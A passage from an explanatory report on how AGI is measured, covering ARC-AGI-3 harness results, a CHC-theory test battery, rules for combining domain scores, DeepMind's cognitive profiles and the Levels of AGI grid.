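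Astra's notes help explain how it did this. Earlier models had described the games loosely or borrowed the rules of other games, whereas Astra invented a compact notation for each game. In s5i5, a game with parts that grow and shrink, its notes contained plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where the first number in each instruction is a part's colour. In another game, it recorded the turn number and the character's position, load and direction on a single line. ARC Prize had seen other models keep similar but less precise notes.

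Before the launch, ARC Prize expected that AI systems might learn to finish the games but would still use many more moves than people. That remains true of systems that search by brute force, but the leading language models generally play about as efficiently as people once they understand a game. ARC Prize takes Astra's result as support for counting moves. The result also suggests that the count adds less information about such models than its designers had hoped, because most of the score depends on whether the model understands the game at all.

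### Testing a model or a whole system

The understanding behind Astra's 99.9 per cent score came from the model, because the adapter preserves what the model has already worked out and contains no advice about the games. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treats Astra's other score, 62.7 per cent, as the more revealing, but its headline goes too far in crediting the harness.

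Other harnesses do contain such advice, and ARC Prize had good reason to keep them off its official leaderboard. As a demonstration, it built one that replays human solutions, so it scores 100 per cent on the public games without any intelligence. More useful harnesses give a model a method for investigating a game. One by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, makes the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan its moves. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, this reached about 99 per cent on the public games. The researchers used the stronger model to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result, a second chance that the human participants did not have.

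Adding tools is not enough to ensure a high score. ARC Prize adapted the agent harness OpenClaw to the games and gave it memory and code execution, but it scored only 5.2 per cent on the public games, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*.

In its technical report, ARC Prize argued that custom harnesses do not carry over to new games. Researchers at Duke University had built one while looking at three public games, and ARC Prize then tested it on the others. On a variant of the game TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0 per cent without the harness and 97.1 per cent with it. On BP35, it scored 0 per cent either way. This is weaker evidence than ARC Prize suggests, because neither game was among the original three, so the harness carried over to one new game and failed on another.

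ARC Prize now reports results from both of its harnesses because they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models through the same minimal interface, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. In Astra's tests, it was about 3.7 times faster and used 49 per cent fewer tokens on the games solved with both harnesses.

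Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind go further and argue for testing the whole AI system, including its tools and surrounding software, and for testing people under the same conditions. Customers never use a bare model, so if a company sells an assistant that can take notes and run code, testing it without those features measures something nobody uses. However, a high score may then depend heavily on engineers who studied the test, which was ARC Prize's original objection. Testing the whole system is most informative when its developers built it for general use rather than for the benchmark.

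The Provider Adapter seems the fairer of ARC Prize's two conditions for comparing models with people, because the participants in San Francisco could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. They had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so giving a model those tools would give it an unfair advantage. In a separate test, Astra could run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize describes the results of that test as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

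The Standard harness is better suited to comparing companies, but an identical interface does not affect every model equally. It disadvantages models trained to keep their plans in private reasoning, compared with models that tend to write them in their replies. Some of Fable 5.2's lead may therefore reflect better note-taking, which is a real ability but not quite the same as learning a new game quickly.

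### What a full score leaves open

ARC Prize warned at the launch that a full score would not prove AGI, and it repeated the warning in September after OpenAI cited Astra's result to support its claim to have reached AGI. It called Astra's performance meaningful progress but noted that the games have a narrow format and fixed rules. Each game also has a definite goal chosen in advance by its designer, which a player must discover without ever having to decide which goals are worth having. Many real tasks have no winning state, and the same action may have different effects on different days.

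The games also cover only a small sample of human skills, and people usually finish one in a few minutes. They don't show whether a system could learn a trade over several months or apply what it learned in one game to another.

The next version, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on what ARC Prize calls the "invention gap", tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. The organisers think AI systems can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, and cite the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. They are also considering how to test recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

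Invention will be harder to score than the games in ARC-AGI-3. Each game had a known ending, and testers could count how many moves people needed to reach it. Testers may have no answer to check a new idea against, and ten members of the public in a 90-minute session are unlikely to provide a useful human baseline.

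## A battery built from a theory of human abilities

The battery that Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025 gives a tenth of its marks for remembering things for days, which the ARC-AGI-3 games do not require. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent overall and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent, but both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

A system that scores 100 per cent is an AGI by the paper's definition. Most of the 33 authors are AI researchers, but one is the psychologist Kevin McGrew, a defender of CHC theory.

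### From the theory to a hundred points

Hendrycks's group turned CHC theory into a marking scheme. They chose ten domains, each corresponding to one or more of the theory's broad abilities, and gave each domain 10 points. They divided the domains into narrower abilities worth a few points each and wrote sample tasks for these abilities, often setting a pass mark on an existing test.

The table gives a simplified task from each domain and the two models' points.

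| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain the difference between nominal and real interest rates | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Find the critical points of a function of two variables | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Choose the missing figure in a matrix puzzle | 0 | 7 |
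| Working memory | Say whether two sequences of five notes are the same | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Answer questions about a story from two days ago | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find a path to the centre of a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Close the tabs in a browser window one by one | 3 | 3 |
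| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The ten domains correspond to thirteen broad abilities, because general knowledge combines two and speed combines three. The version of the theory described earlier has about eight. Psychologists keep revising the list. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which also uses CHC theory to score AI systems, calls the theory "continuously reorganized".

Some of the tasks do not come from CHC theory. Hendrycks and colleagues give 11 points for theory of mind (working out what other people know and want), planning, adapting to a changed rule, avoiding false answers and speaking in a natural voice, but they match none of these to a narrow ability in CHC theory. All five are reasonable to expect of an AI system, but the research behind CHC theory gives no particular reason to include them.

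### One domain in detail

On-the-spot reasoning is the battery's name for fluid intelligence. GPT-4 earned nothing for it, and GPT-5 earned 7 points.

| Ability | Points | Main requirement for full points | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 2 | 86% on LogiQA 2.0, a set of logic questions | 2 |
| Induction | 4 | A place in the top tenth of people on matrix puzzles, in words and in pictures | 2 |
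| Theory of mind | 2 | 87.5% on one published test and 85.4% on another | 2 |
| Planning | 1 | 90% on each of two planning tests | 1 |
| Adaptation | 1 | Fewer than 15 errors on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test | 0 |

In one deduction question, David knows both Jack and Ms Lin, Mr Zhang knows Jack, and Jack knows Ms Lin. Everyone who knows Jack has a master's degree, and everyone who knows Ms Lin is from Shanghai. The test-taker has to work out that David has a master's degree and is from Shanghai. In a theory-of-mind question, a shopper picks up a sealed can of crisps that have gone mouldy, and the test-taker has to judge whether she is likely to know about the mould.

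The researchers test induction with two private sets of Raven-style matrices that they wrote, and they present each set both as pictures and in words. For each format, they average the model's percentile rank among people across the two sets. An average below the 50th percentile earns no points, one from the 50th up to the 90th earns 1, and one at the 90th or above earns 2, for a maximum of 4 points across the two formats. The 90th percentile corresponds to an IQ of about 119.

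GPT-5 probably lost its induction points because the puzzles were pictures. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher on matrix puzzles described in words than on the original images. Khoja, who also co-wrote the battery, and Hiscott blame perception more than reasoning. They cite an engineer's finding that models did much worse on ARC-AGI puzzles when the grids were enlarged, even though the logic stayed the same. Models have since improved. GPT-5.6 scored an IQ of 136 on secret matrix puzzles with or without vision, and would earn all 4 points if it did as well on the private sets.

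In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, such as colour or shape, and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this task as related to ARC-AGI-3, and their matrix puzzles as related to ARC-AGI. The abilities these two tasks test are together worth 5 of the battery's 100 points.

### Where GPT-5 gained and where it did not

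GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 overall. At least 12 of those points came from handling images and sound, which the tested version of GPT-4 could not do, and another 13 came from reasoning and mathematics.

The mathematics section goes up to competition algebra and multivariable calculus, and GPT-5 already has full marks on it. GPT-6 Astra therefore could not score higher than GPT-5 there, even though it got a near-perfect score on the far harder problems of FrontierMath Tier 4.

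In other domains, the pass marks hide progress. To earn the 2 points for visual reasoning, a model has to exceed 80 per cent on each of five tests. On part of one of them, a set of spatial puzzles called SPACE, Khoja and Hiscott give scores of 88.9 per cent for people, 70.8 for GPT-5 and 43.8 for the older GPT-4o. GPT-5 closed more than half of the gap between GPT-4o and people but still got zero for visual reasoning.

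Both models got 4 of the 10 points for retrieving memories. They could produce ideas quickly, but neither earned any of the 4 points for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Those points require a model to answer SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, without looking anything up and to hallucinate on fewer than 5 per cent of the questions. According to Khoja and Hiscott, GPT-5 hallucinated on more than 30 per cent. Anthropic's Claude models did far better, though not yet as well as people.

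The zero for long-term memory storage is the most striking result because the tasks are ordinary. A tester might give the system a phone number, a set of faces with names, a 3,000-word story and a made-up cipher. In a new session, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, the system has to repeat the number, name the faces, explain the plot and use the cipher. Other tasks come after a week's worth of experiences, including one that tests whether the system still signs a user's emails as the user asked.

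Models fail at long-term memory because their parameters normally stay fixed after training, so a conversation doesn't change the model. Khoja and Hiscott think that ordinary engineering could supply most of the other missing points, but that long-term memory needs a breakthrough on the scale of the first reasoning models in 2024. Their essay describes GPT-5 as roughly halfway to AGI. It does have roughly half the points, but more than half the work may remain, because long-term memory might take longer than all the other domains.

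### Grading by hand

Most AI benchmarks are fixed sets of questions that software can mark. Hendrycks and colleagues instead published a specification of what a system must be able to do, and anyone can test a system against it by hand. They often name an existing test, but they usually treat a good score on it as necessary but not sufficient. When they do accept a score as sufficient, they generally also require checks for memorised answers, such as rewording the questions.

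This approach avoids some familiar problems. Developers can't train a model on the exact questions a tester has just written, as they can with a published set. If a named test becomes saturated, or turns out to have a shortcut as the RAVEN puzzles did, testers can replace it without changing the definition of AGI. People can also judge things that software judges badly, such as whether a synthetic voice sounds natural.

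The disadvantage is that the score depends on the grader. The researchers accept this, and expect people to publish their own estimates and decide whether other graders' judgements are reasonable. Many tasks are worth a single point, so two graders who disagreed about ten of them could be 10 points apart, a third of the difference between GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores. The paper reports neither a margin of error nor how often independent graders agree.

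It also gives no total score for a person. Some pass marks come from human results, such as the 86 per cent for deduction, but others are round numbers the researchers chose.

### Models released since GPT-5

In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there appears to be no published total score for any model released in 2026.

The best models of 2026 probably earn most of the points for reasoning, given their results on matrix puzzles and ARC-AGI-3. Their scores for long-term memory are much harder to guess. In September 2026, AGI Society collected GPT-6 Astra's results in areas such as reasoning, computer use, software engineering and science, and noted that nobody had directly tested it on some other proposed components of general intelligence. None of the headline scores it collected shows whether Astra could recall a story after two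 days.

In October 2025, Khoja gave a 50 per cent chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 per cent chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote, in a note on his essay with Hiscott, that the latest models had made him more confident in this forecast.

### Notes and search engines in place of memory

Hendrycks and colleagues ban external tools such as internet search from the long-term memory tests. They argue that developers use a model's strengths to make up for its weaknesses, and that these "capability contortions" make the model look more general than it is. For example, a developer can put all of a project's files into the context window, the text a model can read at one time, so that the model doesn't have to remember them. A developer can also connect a search engine so that the model looks up facts it would otherwise get wrong.

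They object to long context windows mainly for practical reasons. Processing so much text takes a lot of computation and can overload the model's attention, and they say the method fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. They also do not think that searching a database for facts can replace a memory that grows and changes with the model's own experience. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) similarly says that models use these methods to "fake persistence".

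The opposing view is that what a system can do matters, not how it does it. *a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes the claim that some AGIs would score 100 per cent from the claim that all of them would. It rejects the second because a generally intelligent system could rely on methods that the tests forbid, and the battery would then wrongly fail it.

An accountant who cannot form new memories but keeps an excellent notebook could satisfy her employer, as long as she finds the right page in time, but a neurologist would still diagnose amnesia. The ban on tools suits a test of whether, as in the neurologist's diagnosis, the ability itself is present. It also matches the practice of psychologists, who don't let people consult notes during a memory test.

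Good notes would be enough for most of the tasks, so the tasks don't show that notes are inadequate. A system that saved every conversation to a file and searched the file well could repeat the phone number and apply the cipher perfectly. Notes seem most likely to fail on tasks that take a person months of practice, such as learning to sense that a set of accounts is wrong, and the battery has no tasks of this kind.

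It is also hard to distinguish a system from its tools. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might be a module that continually adjusts the model's parameters. A module that stores and retrieves text could serve some of the same purposes, and it isn't obvious why only the first should count as part of the system. They also allow internet search for questions about current affairs, which a model with fixed parameters could not otherwise answer.

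Results on ARC-AGI-3 provide some evidence that notes help a model but leave out useful information, even within a single game. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's Standard harness, which preserves only a model's notes, and scored much higher when it could also keep its reasoning.

To test the practical argument, someone could run the memory tasks with and without a notes file, and extend the delay from two days to several months. If the system still did well with notes, at a reasonable cost, its lack of built-in memory would matter much less to its users. GPT-5's score of zero describes the model by itself and doesn't show what a product with a good memory system could do.

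### A theory of how people differ

The correlations behind CHC theory can exist only where people's scores differ:

correlation(x, y) = covariance(x, y) / (standard deviation of x × standard deviation of y)

The statistics behind CHC theory rely on covariance, which measures how far two sets of scores vary together. Suppose a hundred adults all recognise every chair in a set of photographs. The standard deviation of their scores is 0, so the correlation with any other test is undefined, and the statistics cannot detect an ability to recognise chairs. CHC theory could therefore omit abilities that nearly every adult has but a machine might lack.

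Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by including some very easy tasks, such as saying what happens when someone drops a glass bottle on concrete. But they had to think of such tasks themselves, and they cannot use the theory to check whether they missed any.

The theory's divisions may also fit machines badly. The theory separates working memory from reasoning because people who are good at one are not always equally good at the other. For GPT-5, the form of the question seems to matter at least as much as the ability being tested. Within working memory, GPT-5 earned 2 out of 2 points for text, 1 out of 4 for images and 0 out of 2 for sound.

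The researchers say that tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict people's other scores well but may not predict a model's. They weight every domain equally because they don't know which abilities matter most in AI systems. This is a good answer to the objection that they assume a general factor in machines, but it means they are using the theory as a checklist. The evidence for the theory shows how human abilities group together, not that a mind needs all of them.

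Psychologists also dispute the theory as an account of human abilities. In 2019, Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom criticized the evidence for the theory and its consequences for clinical work and policy. Hendrycks and colleagues refer readers to this critique but do not answer it.

Horn and Carroll's disagreement over whether g is real matters little here, because the battery does not measure g. A dispute over whether the broad abilities are separate would matter more, because if two of the ten domains turned out to measure much the same thing, the total would count it twice.

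### How many adults would score 100 per cent

Few graduates would get full marks, although the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests an ordinary graduate. A perfect score requires reaching the 90th percentile on the matrix puzzles, and by definition nine in ten people score below that. It also requires top grades in several American school examinations and recalling a list of 10 to 20 words two days later with at least 90 per cent accuracy.

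Three points are for generating pictures and short videos, which people can't do without equipment. The researchers acknowledge this difference but include the tasks because they consider turning abstract ideas into images an essential part of intelligence today.

They explain that 100 per cent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested area, and not simply someone with a degree. They also say that the battery covers abilities that educated people often have, and not the combined knowledge of all educated people. But even if most educated adults can do each task, very few may be able to do them all. Suppose that an adult has a 95 per cent chance of passing each of 50 tasks, and that the results are independent. The chance of passing all of them is

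0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

or about 8 per cent. The real figure would be higher if people who pass one task tend to pass others, but many capable adults would still fall short.

GPT-5 earned 57 per cent of the points on a demanding checklist, but without results from a sample of adults, we can't tell how far below a typical person that is. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd therefore oversimplifies by describing 100 per cent as the human level.

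Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, warns that definitions of this kind hide choices about which people, tasks and conditions to use. The paper examines the claim that current AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Evidence from 2024 and 2025 could support that claim under a definition based on task performance, but not under Hendrycks's definition. Outperforming an educated adult on many tasks is much easier than matching a highly proficient one on all of them.

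### English tasks and equal weights

The researchers acknowledge that the sample tasks are in English and often assume life in the United States, and they suggest adapting them to other languages and cultures. This might lower some scores, because a model can currently earn all 10 points for reading and writing even if it writes badly in every language but English.

The researchers chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, and accept that others would be reasonable. Deciding what counts as a separate domain also affects the weights. They split long-term memory into storage and retrieval, so together these make up 20 per cent of the total. If they had combined the two and kept nine equal domains, GPT-5 would have scored

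(53 + 2) / 90 ≈ 61 per cent

It scored 53 in total on the other eight domains and 4 out of 20 on long-term memory, which rescales to 2 out of 10.

Other researchers have divided the same theory quite differently. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) uses five domains and gives half the total weight to the senses and movement, which Hendrycks's group mostly leaves out. A program with perfect scores for reasoning and language but no sensory or motor ability could therefore get at most half the total score. Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026), in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, reduce Hendrycks's ten domains to two, fluid and crystallised intelligence. CHC theory describes how abilities are related but doesn't specify how much each should count, so it can't be used to determine which scheme is best.

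Reynolds objects that equal weights treat intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that scored 90 per cent for speed would gain 9 points towards AGI even if it remembered nothing from one session to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise note that a system could score 90 per cent overall on their own battery with zero for long-term memory storage, and they say that this amnesia would severely limit it. They therefore recommend publishing the system's cognitive profile, its score in each domain, along with the total.

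## Combining many scores into one verdict

GPT-5 scored 57 per cent on the battery from Hendrycks and colleagues, which is the plain average of its scores in ten domains. Two other common ways of combining them give a total of zero, because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. A rule that the AI researcher Fares Fourati proposed in 2025 gives about 24 per cent. A group at Google DeepMind would not publish a total.

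### Three totals from the same ten scores

Written as fractions and in the battery's order, GPT-5's scores are

0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.3

The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is their sum divided by ten:

5.7 / 10 = 0.57

The geometric mean is the tenth root of their product:

(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × 0 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = 0

GPT-5 scores 0 for memory storage, so its combined score is 0 and would still be 0 with full marks in the other nine domains. The minimum, which is the lowest score, is also 0.

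All three belong to one family, the generalised mean:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + ... + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores, n is their number, and p sets how much a high score can offset a low one. At p = 1 the formula gives the arithmetic mean. It approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p approaches negative infinity. The table applies the formula to a system with only two scores, 0.9 and 0.1, and to GPT-5.

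| p | Name | Scores of 0.9 and 0.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | — | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0.30 | 0 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.18 | 0 |
| Falling without limit | Minimum | 0.10 | 0 |

A system with two scores of 0.5 would get 0.50 in every row. The rule affects the result only when the scores are uneven, as AI systems' scores usually are.

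### The coherence-based measure

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that the arithmetic mean lets excellence in some domains hide complete failure in another. He does not pick a single stricter value of p, because the strictest ones give almost every uneven system a score near zero. He averages over all the values from −1 to 1:

Coherence score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

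This is the average height of the curve of M(p) plotted against p. GPT-5 scores 24 per cent and GPT-4 scores 7 per cent.

A negative p means dividing by the score, which is impossible when the score is zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth. The tenth root of one millionth is about 0.25, so his geometric mean for GPT-5 is 16 per cent, although the true value is 0. He also uses an arithmetic mean of 58 per cent, which he gives as the total that Hendrycks and colleagues reported, but the ten scores in their paper add up to 57.

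Neither detail changes the result much. Starting from 57 lowers the coherence score to about 23 per cent, and using a true zero as well lowers it to about 22.

The coherence score is far more sensitive to the weakest domain than the plain average is. If GPT-5 earned one of the ten points for memory storage, its plain average would rise from 57 to 58 per cent, but its coherence score would rise from 23 to about 48. Fourati tried a similar change, raising memory storage to 30 per cent, and considers the large gain informative because it shows where improvement matters most. But the same sensitivity produces some odd rankings. A system with full marks in nine domains and nothing for memory storage would get about 38 per cent, while GPT-5 with that one memory point would score about ten points higher.

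Fourati supports his measure by noting that 24 per cent is closer than 58 to GPT-5's ARC-AGI-2 results of about 10 to 18 per cent. This is weak evidence, since percentages on different tests have no common scale. The agreement also may not hold for later models. GPT-5.5 scored 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, but its coherence score could be no higher than about 38 if it still stored no long-term memories.

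Fourati also notes that the ten domain scores are themselves sums of smaller scores, which hide weaknesses in the same way. GPT-5 scores 70 per cent for on-the-spot reasoning despite failing the test of adapting to a changed rule. A weighted geometric mean would lower that score to 19 per cent and its 60 per cent for auditory processing almost to zero. He concludes that even 24 per cent is optimistic. However, this argument has no obvious stopping point. If testers applied the geometric mean to every small ability, one complete failure would reduce the total to zero, even for a brilliant adult who couldn't keep a beat.

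### When a strength can make up for a weakness

The right rule for combining scores depends on how tasks use the abilities. If a job consists of many separate tasks, each needing one of ten abilities, and every ability is needed equally often, a worker's overall success rate is the arithmetic mean of the ten scores. In that case, strength in one ability offsets weakness in another.

Now suppose that every task needs all ten abilities in turn, and that failure at any step spoils it. To take an order by telephone, for example, a waiter has to hear the caller, remember the dishes and write them down. If the steps are independent, the chance of success is the product of the scores, and the geometric mean ranks workers in the same order as that product. If any score is zero, both are zero, just as a waiter who cannot hear the caller gets no orders right.

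Abilities can also substitute for each other. A person can get home by remembering the way or by reading a map, so someone who does either well will get there. For such tasks the best score matters most, and even the arithmetic mean is too strict.

No single rule for combining scores suits every weakness. A blind adult would score zero on visual processing, and therefore zero overall under the geometric mean or the minimum, although blindness plainly does not remove general intelligence. After brain surgery for epilepsy in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of new events, but his IQ was above average. He would have scored highly on an ordinary average, even though he needed care for the rest of his life.

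Fourati defends his stricter rule with two findings from psychology. People who are good at one mental ability tend to be good at others, and limits on working memory or speed can hold back reasoning. The second finding helps his case, but the first does not show that a strength cannot offset a weakness. Psychologists allow such offsetting when they add up subtest scores to calculate overall IQ on the Wechsler scale.

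He also compares a mind to an engineered system that can work only as well as its weakest part. Hendrycks and colleagues make the same comparison, using an engine as the example, but still add up their domain scores. The comparison fits memory storage better than it fits a sense of rhythm, because many more tasks depend on memory.

Another option is to set a separate threshold for each family of tests, such as reasoning or memory. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes taking a system's worst result in each family and awarding a level only if every one of these results meets its family's threshold for that level. A strong result in one family then can't make up for a failure in another, but designers can set lower thresholds where a weakness does little harm. They still have to decide how much harm each weakness does, with little evidence to guide them.

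### DeepMind's profile without a total

Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind avoid choosing a mean by reporting a cognitive profile, with a separate result for each of ten faculties. Eight of these are building blocks:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning, resisting impulses and switching between approaches

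The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require several of the eight together.

The testers would give the system a range of tasks for each faculty, keep the tasks secret, and have an outside body check the tasks and the results. A large, representative sample of adults with a secondary education would do the same tasks, and the system's score for each faculty would be the percentage of these adults it outperforms.

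Burnell and colleagues describe three possible profiles. A system below the human median in even one of the ten faculties has "significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle with some real tasks. A system above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many settings. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample, though Burnell and colleagues would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

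Most people have significant cognitive weaknesses by the first of these descriptions. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlates at 0.5, which is realistic for mental tests, only one person in eleven is above the median in all ten. About one in 100,000 is at the 99th percentile in all ten. Requiring a given percentile in all ten applies the minimum rule to percentiles, so it describes someone whose abilities are unusually even as well as high.

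Testers also have to combine the tasks within each faculty. Burnell and colleagues suggest either adding the results or using item-response theory, a statistical method that estimates each task's difficulty and each test-taker's ability at the same time. The choice could matter a great deal for memory, because that faculty includes knowledge of facts as well as memory of particular events and of planned actions. A model that knew far more facts than any person but remembered nothing from yesterday might score above the median. A respectable memory score could then conceal GPT-5's largest weakness on the other battery, unless the learning tasks exposed it.

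The framework does ask testers to report how uncertain each result is, which the AGI Score does not. The uncertainty matters more when a system has to pass in every faculty. Suppose a system is truly a little above the median in all ten, and each measurement has a 90 per cent chance of showing this. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten measurements come out above the median is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

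so the system would fail about two times in three.

### What the Kaggle competition produced

Half of the faculties had no good tests. On 17 March 2026, DeepMind and Kaggle opened a competition to create them, with separate tracks for learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes: $10,000 for each of the top two entries in every track, and $25,000 for each of the four best entries overall. Entrants had a month to submit, and DeepMind promised to announce the results on 1 June.

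*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* describes Turn Bench, which won a prize for executive functions. It has two sets of simple games. In one, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them automatically, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days of the game on a farm it could no longer finish in time, and kept building after calling the decision "a critical mistake".

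In the other set, the player has three creatures and must discover by fighting which of them beat which opponents. Qwen3-30B, an open model, found an ideal match on its third turn but then used many more turns confirming that its other creatures were worse. By the time it settled on a plan, the game was about to reverse which creatures were strong.

These failures are revealing, but Turn Bench's human testing falls far short of the baseline that DeepMind's framework requires. Its designer tried the games on five people, who all found them trivial. The same account also acknowledges that a model's score depends on the wording of the prompt as well as on its ability, and that nobody has shown that success in the games predicts success at real work.

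*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry in the same track, so the competition has added to the supply of tests. By early December 2026, however, there appeared to be no published profile of any real system across the ten faculties; the three profiles in DeepMind's paper are of invented systems. *Gubernaut* (2026), a paper about a software add-on meant to steady a language model's emotional behaviour, applies the framework more narrowly, to assess how much difference the add-on makes. It claims measured effects on two faculties and some evidence of better social cognition, but does not compare the social cognition results with those of people.

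On 24 November, DeepMind introduced a different kind of test, with 544 prompts for measuring how reliable language models are (Kelly, 2026, *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*). According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, the prompts are simple everyday questions meant to test whether a model answers correctly every time.

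Combining repeated attempts raises the same problem as combining multiple abilities. A model that answers a question correctly 99 per cent of the time has only about a 90 per cent chance of getting it right ten times in a row. The second figure is more useful to someone who will ask the question every day and cannot check the answers.

### Levels of AGI

Two and a half years before the cognitive framework, some of the same DeepMind researchers proposed a way to grade systems without a single cut-off for AGI. In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) set out "Levels of AGI", a grid of performance against breadth. A system is narrow if it does a clearly defined set of tasks, and general if it does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills.

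| Level | Performance required | Narrow example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, a grammar checker |
| 4. Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins |

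Level 0 is for technology without AI, such as a calculator. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues put ChatGPT and its rivals in the general column at level 1, "Emerging AGI". They thought level 2, "Competent AGI", came closest to what most people mean by AGI, and that OpenAI's definition, based on outperforming people at most valuable work, was nearer to level 4.

A general system has to reach the required percentile on "most" cognitive tasks, a word Morris and colleagues deliberately left vague. They expected the share to be very high but probably below 100 per cent, because people are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also left open which tasks to include and whether some, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. The grid therefore lets strong results make up for weak ones more than DeepMind's later "all ten" profiles do, but the exact amount is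 undefined.

The two columns are also a crude measure of breadth. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify AI systems, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) criticised the grid for this in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. They reportedly proposed five degrees of generality, based on how many tasks a system masters and how varied they are. Five degrees would distinguish a chess program from a system that handles all office work but cannot interpret a picture. Assigning a system to a degree would still require a list of tasks to count.

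### One invented system under different thresholds

Suppose that testers give DeepMind's tasks to 1,000 adults and to an invented AI system, with these results:

| Faculty | Share of people the system outperforms |
|---|---|
| Perception | 70% |
| Generation | 99.6% |
| Attention | 85% |
| Learning | 45% |
| Memory | 97% |
| Reasoning | 99.4% |
| Metacognition | 58% |
| Executive functions | 76% |
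| Problem solving | 100% |
| Social cognition | 88% |

The system is above the median in nine faculties, at or above the 99th percentile in three, and better than the best person in one. It passes if AGI requires beating the median in nine of the ten faculties, but fails if AGI requires all ten, because its learning is below the median. Raising learning from the 45th to the 51st percentile would make it pass either way, but it would still be seven faculties short of the 99th-percentile standard and nine short of the best-human standard. The average of its percentiles, about 82, doesn't show which of these standards it meets.

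On the IQ scale, the median is 100 and the 99th percentile is about 135, but the best person's score depends on how many people the testers recruit. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 people would typically score about 138, the best of 1,000 about 149 and the best of 10,000 about 158. A developer could therefore reach "best human" more easily by paying for a smaller study. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile partly because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to calculate. Morris's level 5 is even harder to establish because it requires a system to outperform everyone alive, and no sample includes everyone.

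The choice of comparison group can matter as much as the percentile. Morris and colleagues compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so they would judge its written English against people who are fluent and literate. For example, a system might outperform 85 per cent of all adults on a test of reading music. If 80 of every 100 adults can't read music, the system has beaten those 80 but only 5 of the 20 who can. This puts it at the 25th percentile of people who can read music, well below "Competent".

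Percentiles also hide the size of a gap at either end of the scale. A system that remembers nothing and one that remembers slightly less than the most forgetful person in the sample both get a percentile of zero. Developers could close most of the gap to human memory without raising the system's percentile.

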